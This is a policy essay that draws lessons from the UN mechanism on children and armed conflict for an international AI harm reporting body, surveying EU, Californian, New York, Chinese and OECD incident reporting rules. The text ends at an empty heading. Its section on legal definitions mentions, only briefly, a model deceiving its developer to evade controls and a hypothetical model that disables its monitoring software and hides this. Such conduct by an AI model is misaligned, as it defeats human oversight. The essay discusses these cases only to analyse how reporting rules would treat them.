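# Designing a verified international reporting system for serious AI harms: lessons from the UN mechanism on children and armed conflict

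## How the UN mechanism on children and armed conflict works

Serious harms from AI systems can cross borders, and the companies and public agencies responsible usually hold most of the evidence. No international body verifies such harms or names those behind them. The United Nations has done both for violations against children in war since 2005, and its experience suggests some of what a similar system for AI would need.

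Under the UN's Monitoring and Reporting Mechanism (MRM), UN staff in conflict countries collect and check information about six kinds of act against children. Once a year the Secretary-General publishes the results and lists the parties responsible. A "party" is any armed force or armed group that the Secretary-General can name. UN officials then negotiate with the listed parties over what they must do to come off the list.

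### From the Machel study to resolution 1612

In 1993 the General Assembly asked for a study of children in armed conflict, and Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali assigned it to Graça Machel of Mozambique. Machel's report of August 1996 estimated that wars had killed two million children in a decade and seriously injured or permanently disabled three times as many. The United Nations' *Study on the evolution of the Children and Armed Conflict mandate 1996-2021* (2022) traces what followed. In December 1996 the General Assembly created the post of Special Representative for Children and Armed Conflict, a senior official who acts for the Secretary-General on the subject. The first holder, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, took office in 1997 and spent the early years mainly on advocacy.

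The Security Council took up the issue in 1999, and the Secretary-General's first annual report to it, in 2000, was largely narrative, with few figures. In 2001, resolution 1379 asked the Secretary-General to attach a list of parties that recruited or used children. The Council requested this list before the UN had a system for checking it. In the report covering 2004, the Secretary-General still complained that UN staff in the field had no coherent system for monitoring and reporting.

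In 2003 the Security Council asked for talks with the parties on time-bound plans to stop recruiting children. In 2004 it asked for a systematic reporting mechanism and warned that it might impose sanctions on parties that failed to make such a plan or keep to it. In 2005 Resolution 1612 set up the mechanism and a Security Council Working Group to act on its reports.

The Council expanded the agenda again on 19 October 2026, when all 15 members voted for a Greek-drafted resolution on digital technologies. According to *安理会全票通过防范数字技术侵害冲突中儿童的决议* (Wang, 2026), the resolution warns that parties to conflict use these technologies to recruit and abduct children, and urges states to press digital platforms to reduce the risk.

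### The six grave violations

The UN chose six violations because they were especially serious and monitors could realistically track them. The definitions below come from the United Nations' *MRM Field Manual* (2014), a handbook for staff in conflict countries. The last column gives the year the Security Council made each violation a ground for putting a party on the list.

| Grave violation | What it covers | Ground for listing since |
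|---|---|---|
| Recruitment or use of children | Enlistment, forced or voluntary, and use in any role, including cook, porter, messenger or spy | 2001 |
| Killing or maiming | Death or serious, permanent injury from any action in the conflict, including crossfire and landmines | 2009 |
| Rape and other grave sexual violence | Rape, attempted rape, sexual slavery, forced marriage, forced pregnancy and similar acts | 2009 |
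| Attacks on schools or hospitals | Attacks that destroy a building wholly or in part; monitors may also report occupation, shelling and harm to staff | 2011 |
| Abduction | Unlawful seizure of a child, for a time or for good, for any form of exploitation | 2015 |
| Denial of humanitarian access | Deliberate obstruction of aid that children need to survive, and serious obstacles to aid workers | Not a ground |

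An act must also be linked to an armed conflict, the victim must be under 18, and the perpetrator must belong to a state's armed forces or to an armed group. Violence by ordinary civilians normally falls outside the mechanism.

The definitions have a large effect on the count. Killing and maiming do not require intent, so the count includes children who step on old mines as well as those shot by soldiers. Forced recruitment counts as both recruitment and abduction, so the number of violations differs from the number of children. Monitors can also report other harms that matter locally, such as the detention of children suspected of belonging to armed groups, but these are not counted among the six grave violations.

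### One report, from alert to delisting

In a hypothetical case, fighters from an armed group seize a 14-year-old boy in his village and make him carry ammunition.

**The alert.** A nurse at an aid organisation's clinic hears about the boy from his aunt. The UN wants humanitarian staff to know about the mechanism and to send an alert when they come across a violation in their ordinary work. The organisation may be a formal member of the UN's monitoring group in the country, or it may pass on information quietly because open membership would endanger its staff. The alert moves to the next stage before anyone has checked the claim.

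**The country task force** is the UN-led group that collects, checks and endorses reports. The most senior UN official in the country co-chairs it with the representative of UNICEF, the UN children's agency. Its members are the UN bodies working there, such as the refugee agency, the human rights office and any peacekeeping mission. The chairs can invite non-governmental organisations or a national human rights commission to join, provided they are independent of every party to the conflict. Task force members decide whether the information about the boy meets the mechanism's evidence standard, which is lower than a court's.

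The task force has a duty to help the boy as well as to record what happened to him. Under the United Nations' *MRM Guidelines* (2014), which set out who does what in the mechanism, it first uses the information locally, to press for his release and direct his family to services. The record it sends on states what happened, to whom, where, when and who did it. Public reports leave out the names of victims and witnesses.

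**UN headquarters.** The chairs send their verified information to the Special Representative's office in New York. That office has no field presence, according to the UN's page on the mechanism, so it depends on the task forces for its facts. Its staff compile the submissions, check them for inconsistencies and send questions back to the task forces. Other UN departments comment on the drafts before the Secretary-General's office clears them. Urgent matters can be reported faster through an unpublished note to the Security Council's Working Group, for which each country can send up to three pages every three months.

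**The annual report.** The Secretary-General publishes the report in his own name, and the Security Council holds an open debate on it. At this stage the boy's case is counted as part of a total. The latest report, the United Nations' *Children and armed conflict* (2026), attributes the recruitment and use of 204 boys in Afghanistan to the Taliban, 62 in combat and 142 in support roles. It came out in June 2026 and covered 2025, so an abduction in January 2025 would have appeared about 17 months later. The total also includes cases from earlier years that the UN verified only in 2025.

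The list of parties appears in two annexes to the report, one for conflicts on the Security Council's formal agenda and one for other situations. Letters beside each name show which violations led to the listing. The Secretary-General decides which parties to list, and can list a party only for a pattern of violations or, in the case of schools and hospitals, repeated attacks.

A listing also formally sets up the monitoring mechanism in a country. Where no party is listed yet, the UN runs a similar but less formal arrangement, which supplies the evidence for a first listing. After that listing, the task force must monitor every party in the country for all six violations, not only the listed party for the conduct that led to its listing.

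The **Security Council's Working Group** includes all 15 Council members and meets about every two months. It works mainly from longer reports on single countries, and adopts conclusions addressed to the parties, governments, donors and UN bodies. It can recommend technical help or more money for child protection, and can send information to the committees that run UN sanctions or to the International Criminal Court. Every decision needs consensus, so any member with an interest in the outcome has a great deal of influence over it. One such member is Russia, a permanent member of the Council whose forces are on the list for their conduct in Ukraine.

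Once an armed group is listed, the task force tries to negotiate an action plan with it. This is a signed agreement with deadlines, in which the group undertakes to end the violations that led to its listing and to prevent new ones. The UN talks to both governments and rebels, and says that doing so implies nothing about a group's legal status. According to the 2022 study, there had been 37 such plans since the start of the mandate. Signing a plan does not take a party off the list. Of the 76 entries in the 2026 annexes, 20 are marked as having an action plan or a similar commitment.

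**Delisting.** The Secretary-General can take a group off the list once the group has completed its plan and the UN has verified that the violations stopped for a full reporting cycle (the year each annual report covers). The group must then give monitors access for at least one more cycle, or it may go back on the list. When every party in a country has been off the list for a cycle, the UN can close the mechanism there.

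Not every removal from the list is evidence that the incentive worked. Two parties were removed in the June 2026 report: Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham in Syria, which had dissolved itself, and Ahl al-Sunna wal-Jama'a in Somalia, which had merged into the national security forces.

### What a place on the list means

The list names individual parties rather than countries. Somalia has three entries: the Somali National Army, the Somali Police Force and the armed group Al-Shabaab, each with its own set of violations. Separate entries let the UN make demands of a particular chain of command, and one force can earn removal while another stays listed. According to KSL's *UN reports record violations of children in conflict*, the 2026 list has the government forces of eight nations and 67 armed groups. The 67 are entries, so a group that operates in several places can be counted more than once, as Jama'atu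 Ahlis Sunna Lidda'awati Wal-Jihad is for the Lake Chad basin, Niger and Nigeria.

A listing is also not a court judgment. The Secretary-General does not rule on whether a situation is legally an armed conflict, or on the legal status of the armed groups in it. According to the United Nations study, when the Council added killing, maiming and sexual violence to the grounds for listing, it referred to "patterns" of violations rather than to crimes. In 2010 the Secretary-General took this to mean that the UN did not have to establish an international crime, which only an investigation or a prosecution could do. A listing carries no penalty in itself, but it exposes a party to publicity, and to sanctions if the Council chooses to impose them.

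Resolution 1612 requires the mechanism to operate with the participation of, and in cooperation with, national governments. The UN has read this narrowly. It asks governments to let monitors into conflict areas, allow contact with armed groups and act on what the monitors find. Governments do not get seats on the task force, and the UN does not need their agreement to monitor and report. This protects the mechanism's independence, since a government's own army may be one of the parties under scrutiny. The UN manual recommends maintaining relations through a separate forum, where the task force chairs meet officials to discuss violations, action plans and the Working Group's conclusions. Many governments have set up committees of several ministries for this purpose.

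Under this arrangement, a government cannot veto the findings, but the monitors still depend on that government in practice. An army that controls the roads can keep them out of an area without objecting to the mechanism. Listed governments can also contest the results afterwards. The United Nations' *‘Children Are Not Expendable’, UN Officials Stress* (2026) reports that both Russia and Israel did so at the Council's debate in June 2026.

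### The figures for 2025

The UN verified 38,558 grave violations in 2025, affecting 24,174 children, more than in any year since the mandate began. Of these children, 3,176 suffered more than one violation. In total, 14,224 children were killed or maimed. The number killed was 6,266, 34 per cent more than the year before. The UN also verified 8,322 incidents of denial of humanitarian access, the recruitment or use of 6,607 children and the abduction of 5,129. Almost a third of the violations, 12,445, took place in Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territory. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had the next highest number, 4,114.

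Government forces were responsible for most of the violations. They were the main perpetrators of killing and maiming, attacks on schools and hospitals, and denial of humanitarian access. The Special Representative's press release, the United Nations' *A Year of Unthinkable Suffering* (2026), describes this as a first in the mandate's 30 years. It matters for the design of any similar system because the actors most able to obstruct monitoring were also responsible for the most violations.

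These counts include only what the UN could confirm, and the true totals are higher. In the United Nations report, the Secretary-General attributes the gap to poor access, attacks on monitors and efforts by some member states to undermine independent human rights work. Funding cuts and the withdrawal of peacekeepers from parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali and Sudan have also reduced the UN's capacity to verify. Year-to-year changes in the counts therefore reflect both changes in violence and changes in how much of it monitors could reach. Given the cuts, better coverage is unlikely to explain the 2025 record.

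### How AI differs

An AI reporting body would start from a weaker position. States had largely agreed the law on children in war before the UN began to list offenders, and by December 2021, 172 states had joined the treaty protocol that restricts the use of children in hostilities. States have no comparable agreement about which AI harms count as violations or who has a duty to prevent them. UN monitors work in the countries concerned, where they can visit a ruined school or talk to a child who has escaped. Evidence of an AI failure, such as usage logs and the exact version of a model, is mostly stored on private servers that outsiders cannot inspect without the owner's help or a legal order. Armed parties usually have a name and a commander, but the UN still could not identify the perpetrator for 284 of the 390 children killed or maimed in Afghanistan in 2025, where mines and other explosives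 were the main cause. In an AI case, the organisations involved may all be known, but responsibility can be hard to assign because one company may have built the model, another adapted it and a third put it to use, each with control over only part of what went wrong.

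## What AI incident reporting already requires

The European Union, China and California already require AI companies to report some serious incidents to a public authority, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. These laws put the duty to report mainly on the company that built the system, because it holds most of the evidence, whereas UN monitors rely on people other than the party responsible, such as a nurse who hears about an abducted boy. The authorities keep most of the AI reports they receive confidential, so the public learns about incidents mainly from the press and from databases that draw on press reports.

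### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. A provider (the Act's term for the company that develops a model or system and markets it under its own name) must track, document and report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". It must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an explainer by the law firm network act legal, quotes the duty in full.

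The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, when its powers to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall began.

Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, supplies one for the companies that sign it. The time allowed depends on the harm, and runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

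- **2 days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights

A company must report an incident even if it only thinks it reasonably likely that its model caused the harm. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, so the company's own actions determine when the 60 days begin. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

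The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form follows the Code's list of nine kinds of information. The first report covers seven of them: the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. A root cause analysis and any related patterns the company has noticed, including near misses, can follow later. The company has to describe the evidence it holds but does not have to submit it, so an AI Office official who wanted to check the account would have to ask for more.

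Neither Article 55 nor the Code obliges the AI Office to verify a report or publish it. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on individual models, but only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. This probably makes companies more willing to report, but it also means an international body could not treat the existence of a report as evidence of fault.

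The Code requires signatories to check outside sources, including media reports, research papers and incident databases, for signs of trouble with their models, and to give users and other companies a way to report incidents to them. In both cases the information reaches the developer first, and the developer decides whether the AI Office should hear about it.

### High-risk systems and the 2026 postponement

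The Act's second duty, in Article 73, covers "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for, such as hiring or policing, or because it is a safety component in a regulated product such as a lift. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and clear accountability among the duty's purposes.

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report to the market surveillance authority, a national product safety regulator, of the country where the incident occurred. The provider normally has 15 days to report, but only 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

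The provider then investigates its own system. It must assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authorities. It must also tell them before altering the system in any way that could affect later study of the causes. This rule matters for verification because a developer can replace a faulty model within hours, leaving investigators nothing to test. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not it has acted. The Commission will therefore hold the only EU-wide collection of these reports. The Act does not require it to publish them, and Article 78 requires everyone who handles them to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

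Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. The Act originally set it to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III. These sections contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and the main duties of the companies that build and use such systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

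Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's start dates, leaves Article 73 with the general start date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore records incident reporting as in force since then for AI in regulated products. There is a good argument against this reading, because the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet, so it is hard to say which systems the duty covers. The Omnibus also leaves most high-risk systems outside the Act if they were on the market before the postponed dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

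Much of what Article 73 depends on is missing even on the earlier date. The postponed part of the Act includes deployers' duty to tell the provider about a serious incident, as well as the duties to build systems that keep logs and to retain those logs. Some countries also lacked a regulator to receive reports. In June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities under the Act, according to the trade news site Forkast. A steady flow of reports is therefore unlikely before December 2027.

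The Omnibus also changed where some reports go. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system that uses it, the company generally reports to the AI Office instead of a national regulator. The same applies to high-risk systems within very large online platforms and search engines. For the largest AI companies, this means reporting to one body instead of up to 27. The AI Office then passes the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

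### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports with the Office of Emergency Services.

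The office must review the reports that developers send, and may review those from the public. The law sets out no method for checking whether a report is accurate, and gives the office no power to inspect a company's systems. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised and aggregated annual summary, so Californians will learn roughly how many incidents it reviewed, but not which companies reported them.

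New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, and the governor signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The amended version requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will receive these reports and publish an annual report.

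There is no federal equivalent. Members of Congress have put forward several proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026.

The American and European laws share a weakness, because a developer can report only what it can see. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested ten real and constructed incidents against reporting criteria they had designed from existing laws and practice in other fields. They point out that the EU Act and SB 53 mostly apply only after harm has occurred. A developer may notice that someone has stolen a model's weights or obtained help with a weapon, but it cannot see any resulting injury, which happens outside its systems. The law may then require neither the developer nor whoever has evidence of the harm to report.

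### China

China has imposed reporting duties on AI services since 2023, mainly to control content. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, a provider that finds unlawful content must remove it, adjust or retrain the model where necessary, and report it to the relevant authorities. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other synthetic media, require a timely report to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In a November 2025 summary of these duties, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that they have no direct link to catastrophic risks.

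China's broader cybersecurity rules set the shortest deadlines. Since 1 November 2025, operators of computer networks in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. They must also submit a final report within 30 days of dealing with the incident. These rules apply when an AI company suffers a large breach or outage, but not when a model gives dangerous medical advice while its servers run normally.

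### Voluntary sharing and public databases

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share details of vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another. The Future of Life Institute could not establish how they use the agreement. It also found few promises to notify governments. Anthropic promised to tell the US government if a model needed more than the company's standard protections, and Google DeepMind said it would aim to share information about a model that posed a serious and unmitigated risk to the public. These commitments concern what a model could do, so a company could meet them without reporting any harm that had happened.

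The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has made the main attempt at an international standard. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that countries can record events in the same way while keeping their own laws. The framework obliges nobody to report and creates no office to receive reports, so its influence depends on whether regulators build it into their own forms. The EU may do so, because the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, which accompanied the draft guidance on Article 73, lists alignment with the OECD's work as an aim.

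The OECD also runs a public AI incidents monitor. Software scans news articles from around the world, picks out those that appear to describe harm or a risk of harm from AI, and groups articles about the same event into one entry. This process is fast, but an entry shows only that news outlets reported something. OECD staff do not interview the people affected or examine the AI system.

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies more on human judgement. Anyone can submit a link to a published account, usually a news story. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one, and write a short entry naming the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and those harmed. As Gomez and colleagues note, the database accepts alleged harms, and later researchers have proposed labels to show how certain a causal claim is. The editors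 check whether a submission fits the database's rules, but they lack the access needed to find out whether the AI system caused the harm.

Both databases have the same gaps as news coverage. A faulty benefits system in a country with few independent journalists may never appear, while a famous chatbot's mistakes attract dozens of articles. As with the UN's figures, an increase in entries can result from better detection as well as from more harm. The databases are still useful for finding leads, much like the unverified alerts that reach a UN country task force.

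| Arrangement | Who reports to whom | Time limit | What becomes public | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (since August 2025) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days for Code signatories; otherwise "without undue delay" | No incident reports | The AI Office can investigate but need not |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (start date open to interpretation) | Providers of high-risk systems, to national regulators or the AI Office | 2 to 15 days | No incident reports | The provider investigates; the regulator must respond within 7 days |
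| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | The office must review developers' reports |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual report | The new office |
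| China, AI content rules (since 2023) | AI service providers, to the internet regulator and other authorities | No fixed number of days | No duty to publish reports | The authorities |
| China, cybersecurity rules (since November 2025) | Network operators, to the authorities | Generally 1 to 4 hours | No duty to publish reports | The authorities |
| OECD incidents monitor | Nobody; software scans the news | None | An entry for each event | Automated sorting of articles |
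| AI Incident Database | Anyone, to the editors | None | Entries that name the alleged parties | Editors check eligibility, not the facts |

### Whether any arrangement already does the whole job

The case for a new international body rests partly on the claim that no existing arrangement combines cross-border scope, independent verification and public naming. This is true of the reporting systems in the table. The two databases cover the world and name companies, but their operators don't investigate incidents. A California office reviews reports, but it serves only one state and will not publish names. The EU's reports come from 27 countries but remain confidential.

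The claim is weaker when applied to the enforcement powers that the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office in 2026. These powers cover AI in very large online platforms and search engines. They also cover AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in its group, developed, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement, so they reach the main chatbots. The AI Office can open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the Act, including after a complaint from a member of the public. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve data, give access to its AI system and explain how it works. They can also appoint outside experts to help.

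An investigation can end in a finding of non-compliance, with fines, or in commitments from the company that the AI Office makes legally binding. The European Union's regulation requires the AI Office to publish these decisions and name the parties. Read literally, the requirement also covers a decision to close a case because there was no breach, which would let a company point to an official document that clears it. On paper, one authority can investigate across 27 countries, check the facts itself and publicly name the company responsible.

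This system is a counterexample to the broadest form of the claim, but it has a different purpose from the UN mechanism. The AI Office investigates whether a company broke the AI Act, whereas the UN establishes whether a party committed one of six harmful acts, without having to establish a crime. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm herself but the company had met its duties under the Act, the AI Office could investigate thoroughly and close the case without ever making a public finding about what the chatbot did to her. The system also stops at the EU's borders. A hospital in Kenya that used the same chatbot could not count on an investigation, and the officials' power to enter premises does not extend to a head office in California.

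Regulators from different countries have also worked together on single cases. In 2020 the British and Australian privacy authorities opened a joint investigation of Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of face images from the internet for facial recognition. Both authorities later published findings against the company by name. Their cooperation combined all three features, but it was a one-off that relied on both countries' existing privacy laws, and each authority reached its own decision.

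The claim is therefore accurate only if narrowed to say that no standing arrangement does all three worldwide, and that none does so for AI harms in general, whether or not someone broke a law. A new body could fill that gap, but it could not simply collect the reports companies already file. Information the AI Office gathers with its new investigative powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. California's law lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign or international bodies. Unless governments change these rules, the new body would have to build its cases from public sources, people who come forward, and whatever companies choose to give it.

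## Deciding which AI harms count and when to name someone

An AI reporting body would need a low threshold for deciding which events people should report and investigators should check, and a higher one for deciding when the evidence justifies putting an organisation on a public list. With a single threshold, the body would either list companies over isolated accidents or miss small incidents that together point to a serious fault.

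### How the UN separates monitoring from listing

Under the UN mechanism, monitors can report a single act without showing intent, but listing requires more. According to the UN manual, a situation may appear in the annual report but not in its annexes either because the UN has too little verified information or because the conduct falls short of the listing threshold.

The annual report can also name a party in its text without listing it. In the June 2026 edition, the United Nations attributed the killing or maiming of 103 children in Afghanistan to Pakistan's armed forces, but did not list those forces in the annexes. Listing goes further than naming because it brings pressure to sign an action plan.

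The Security Council extended the grounds for listing one resolution at a time, from recruitment alone in 2001 to five of the six violations by 2015. Resolution 1882 added killing, maiming and sexual violence in August 2009, and the Council then paused. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, wrote in its *Cross-Cutting Report No. 1* (2011) that members had little interest in 2010 in adding more grounds, and that there was little evidence that parties were signing action plans on the new ones. The Council still added attacks on schools and hospitals in 2011, through resolution 1998, and abduction in 2015, through resolution 2225.

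Denial of humanitarian access still cannot lead to listing, although it happens often. The UN verified 3,931 incidents in 2022 and more than twice as many in 2025. Security Council Report gave several explanations in April 2024. Few Council members wanted a new resolution, partly because some permanent members were sensitive about countries where the violation is common. Aid organisations and other NGOs disagreed about whether denial of access should be a ground for listing. The definition was also so broad that monitors interpreted it inconsistently. The United Nations' *Denial of humanitarian access to children* (2025), a guidance note for field staff, is meant to correct this.

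An AI body could likewise start work before states agree on every harm, by monitoring many harms but listing organisations for only one or two at first. AI-generated sexual images of children would be a plausible starting point, because many countries already outlaw them. The risk is that a harm that embarrasses powerful states never becomes a ground for listing, as has happened with denial of aid for two decades. The body could still publish its counts of that harm.

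### What makes a pattern

In the 2010 annual report, the Secretary-General explained that a "pattern" of violations consists of several connected acts. An isolated incident does not qualify, and neither does the random conduct of one person acting alone. The explanation presumes intentional conduct, although the UN does not have to prove an international crime.

The test is sensible because one soldier shooting a child in defiance of orders is weak evidence of how the army fights. Similar killings by several units are better evidence of a policy, or of commanders who tolerate the practice.

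However, the test sets no minimum number. The UN listed Islamic State Sahel Province for killing or maiming 90 children in Niger in 2025, but did not list Pakistan's forces, which killed or maimed 103 in Afghanistan that year. Watchlist (2021), an NGO that follows the mechanism, identified at least eight parties that were not listed despite killing or maiming more than 100 children in a single year. Political pressure may explain some of those cases better than the wording of the test does.

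It is also unclear how long a party's violations must continue before it is listed. The 2026 report warned five parties that they should be listed if their high numbers recurred in 2026 "without meaningful improvement". They were the armed forces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti's national police, Haiti's Special Security Task Force, Israeli settler groups and, for its conduct in Lebanon, Israel's military. One bad year was evidently not enough in these cases. Such warnings are useful because a party learns what will lead to listing while it still has time to change.

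An AI body should probably publish the number of verified incidents that leads to a listing, since companies would challenge a listing based on an undefined pattern. But if the threshold were ten, a company with nine verified incidents would have a strong motive to dispute the tenth or delay its verification.

Software also makes it harder to say what counts as one act. Suppose a faulty update causes a medical chatbot to recommend the same wrong dose to 300 patients. The pattern test would exclude this case if the AI body recorded it as one incident with 300 victims, but would easily include it if the body recorded 300 incidents with a common cause. The rules would have to define what to count before they set a threshold.

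### Three legal definitions applied to three cases

Existing AI laws help mainly with the lower threshold, because they define what companies must report. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
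- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53 is much narrower. Most of its "critical safety incidents" require harm. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury, and loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. No harm is required when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

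The OECD's non-binding 2024 definitions distinguish an AI incident, in which harm has occurred, from an AI hazard, in which harm could plausibly occur. Each term has a "serious" version.

The three definitions give different answers in the following invented cases.

| Case | EU AI Act | SB 53 | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man dies after a chatbot advises him to combine two medicines | Serious incident, if the advice at least indirectly led to the death | Not a critical safety incident | Serious incident, on the same condition |
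| Criminals use a coding model to break into a hospital group's network and copy patient records | Arguable: the theft may breach obligations to protect personal data | Not a critical safety incident, as nobody was injured and the damage was below $1 billion | Incident, if it violated the patients' rights |
| During routine work inside a laboratory, a model switches off its monitoring software and hides this; staff notice before any harm results | Not a serious incident | Critical safety incident, if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Hazard |

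The chatbot death is reportable under EU law but not California law, and the laboratory near miss is reportable only under California law. A company could comply fully with either law and leave out an event that the other treats as serious. An international body would therefore need its own definition, and the OECD's is the best starting point of the three because it covers all of these cases and separates actual from potential harm.

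Broad definitions are harder to apply, however. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer cannot readily apply the EU's clause on fundamental rights. Someone would first have to identify every relevant obligation, decide what breaches it, and work out which signs of a breach would appear in the company's data. SB 53's numerical thresholds are easy to apply but leave a large gap. In one example from Gomez and colleagues, a security breach affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, yet falls below both of California's catastrophic thresholds. The UN avoided much of this difficulty by defining most of its violations as acts that a monitor can observe, such as the destruction of a school. An AI body could do the same with a category such as "a person needed hospital treatment after following an AI system's advice", and leave the courts to decide whether anyone broke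 the law.

### When an incident needs an international response

In 2026, Gomez and colleagues also proposed eight criteria for deciding when governments should coordinate over an AI incident. An assessor works through them in order and reaches one of three results: escalate, alert or discard.

The assessor first checks that AI contributed to the event and that the event is within scope. Three kinds of event then lead to immediate escalation, even if no one has been harmed yet: an AI system helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or the developer loses control of a model. This follows the World Health Organization's practice for a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, where countries must notify the organization of any case.

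For other events, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and, if there are any, judges them as a group. Harm in the top two of five severity levels is escalated if containing it requires international coordination. The remaining criteria cover near misses and irreversible damage with effects in other countries.

When the researchers applied the criteria to ten test incidents, they escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. Grouping the images made a large difference in the case of Grok, a chatbot whose users created sexualised images of real people without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate level 2 or 3, but the researchers rated the whole group level 4 or 5. But they report that the case did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm when they used the scale's numerical descriptions, which suggests that the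 decision to escalate depended more on their judgement than on the scale. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

One of the discarded cases concerned an Israeli military targeting system. It was discarded because existing AI rules usually exclude military uses. An AI body might have to exclude them too, but the UN mechanism could still record some of the harm. If an air strike kills a child, it can record the death whatever software selected the target.

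These criteria suit the lower threshold better than the higher one. The researchers escalated a case in which hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. Governments needed to know about it, but Anthropic had detected and disrupted the campaign. A rule that listed the developer after every escalation would have penalised the company for doing so.

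### Near misses

Near misses should have a separate category. In another of the test cases, security researchers broke into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, the keys that let software into an account. The harm was moderate, but a criminal with the same access could have caused much more. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose an alert for near misses that reveal a poorly controlled risk relevant to other developers or countries.

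No binding AI framework requires companies to report near misses in general, according to Gomez and colleagues. International aviation rules require investigations of near misses under a no-blame principle. AI near misses usually come to light because a company's own staff notice them, and fewer staff would report them if doing so could put their employer on a public list. An AI body should therefore follow the aviation approach and collect reports of near misses without treating them as grounds for listing. If a company deliberately hid a near miss, the body could list the company for the concealment.

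### Harms without a single event

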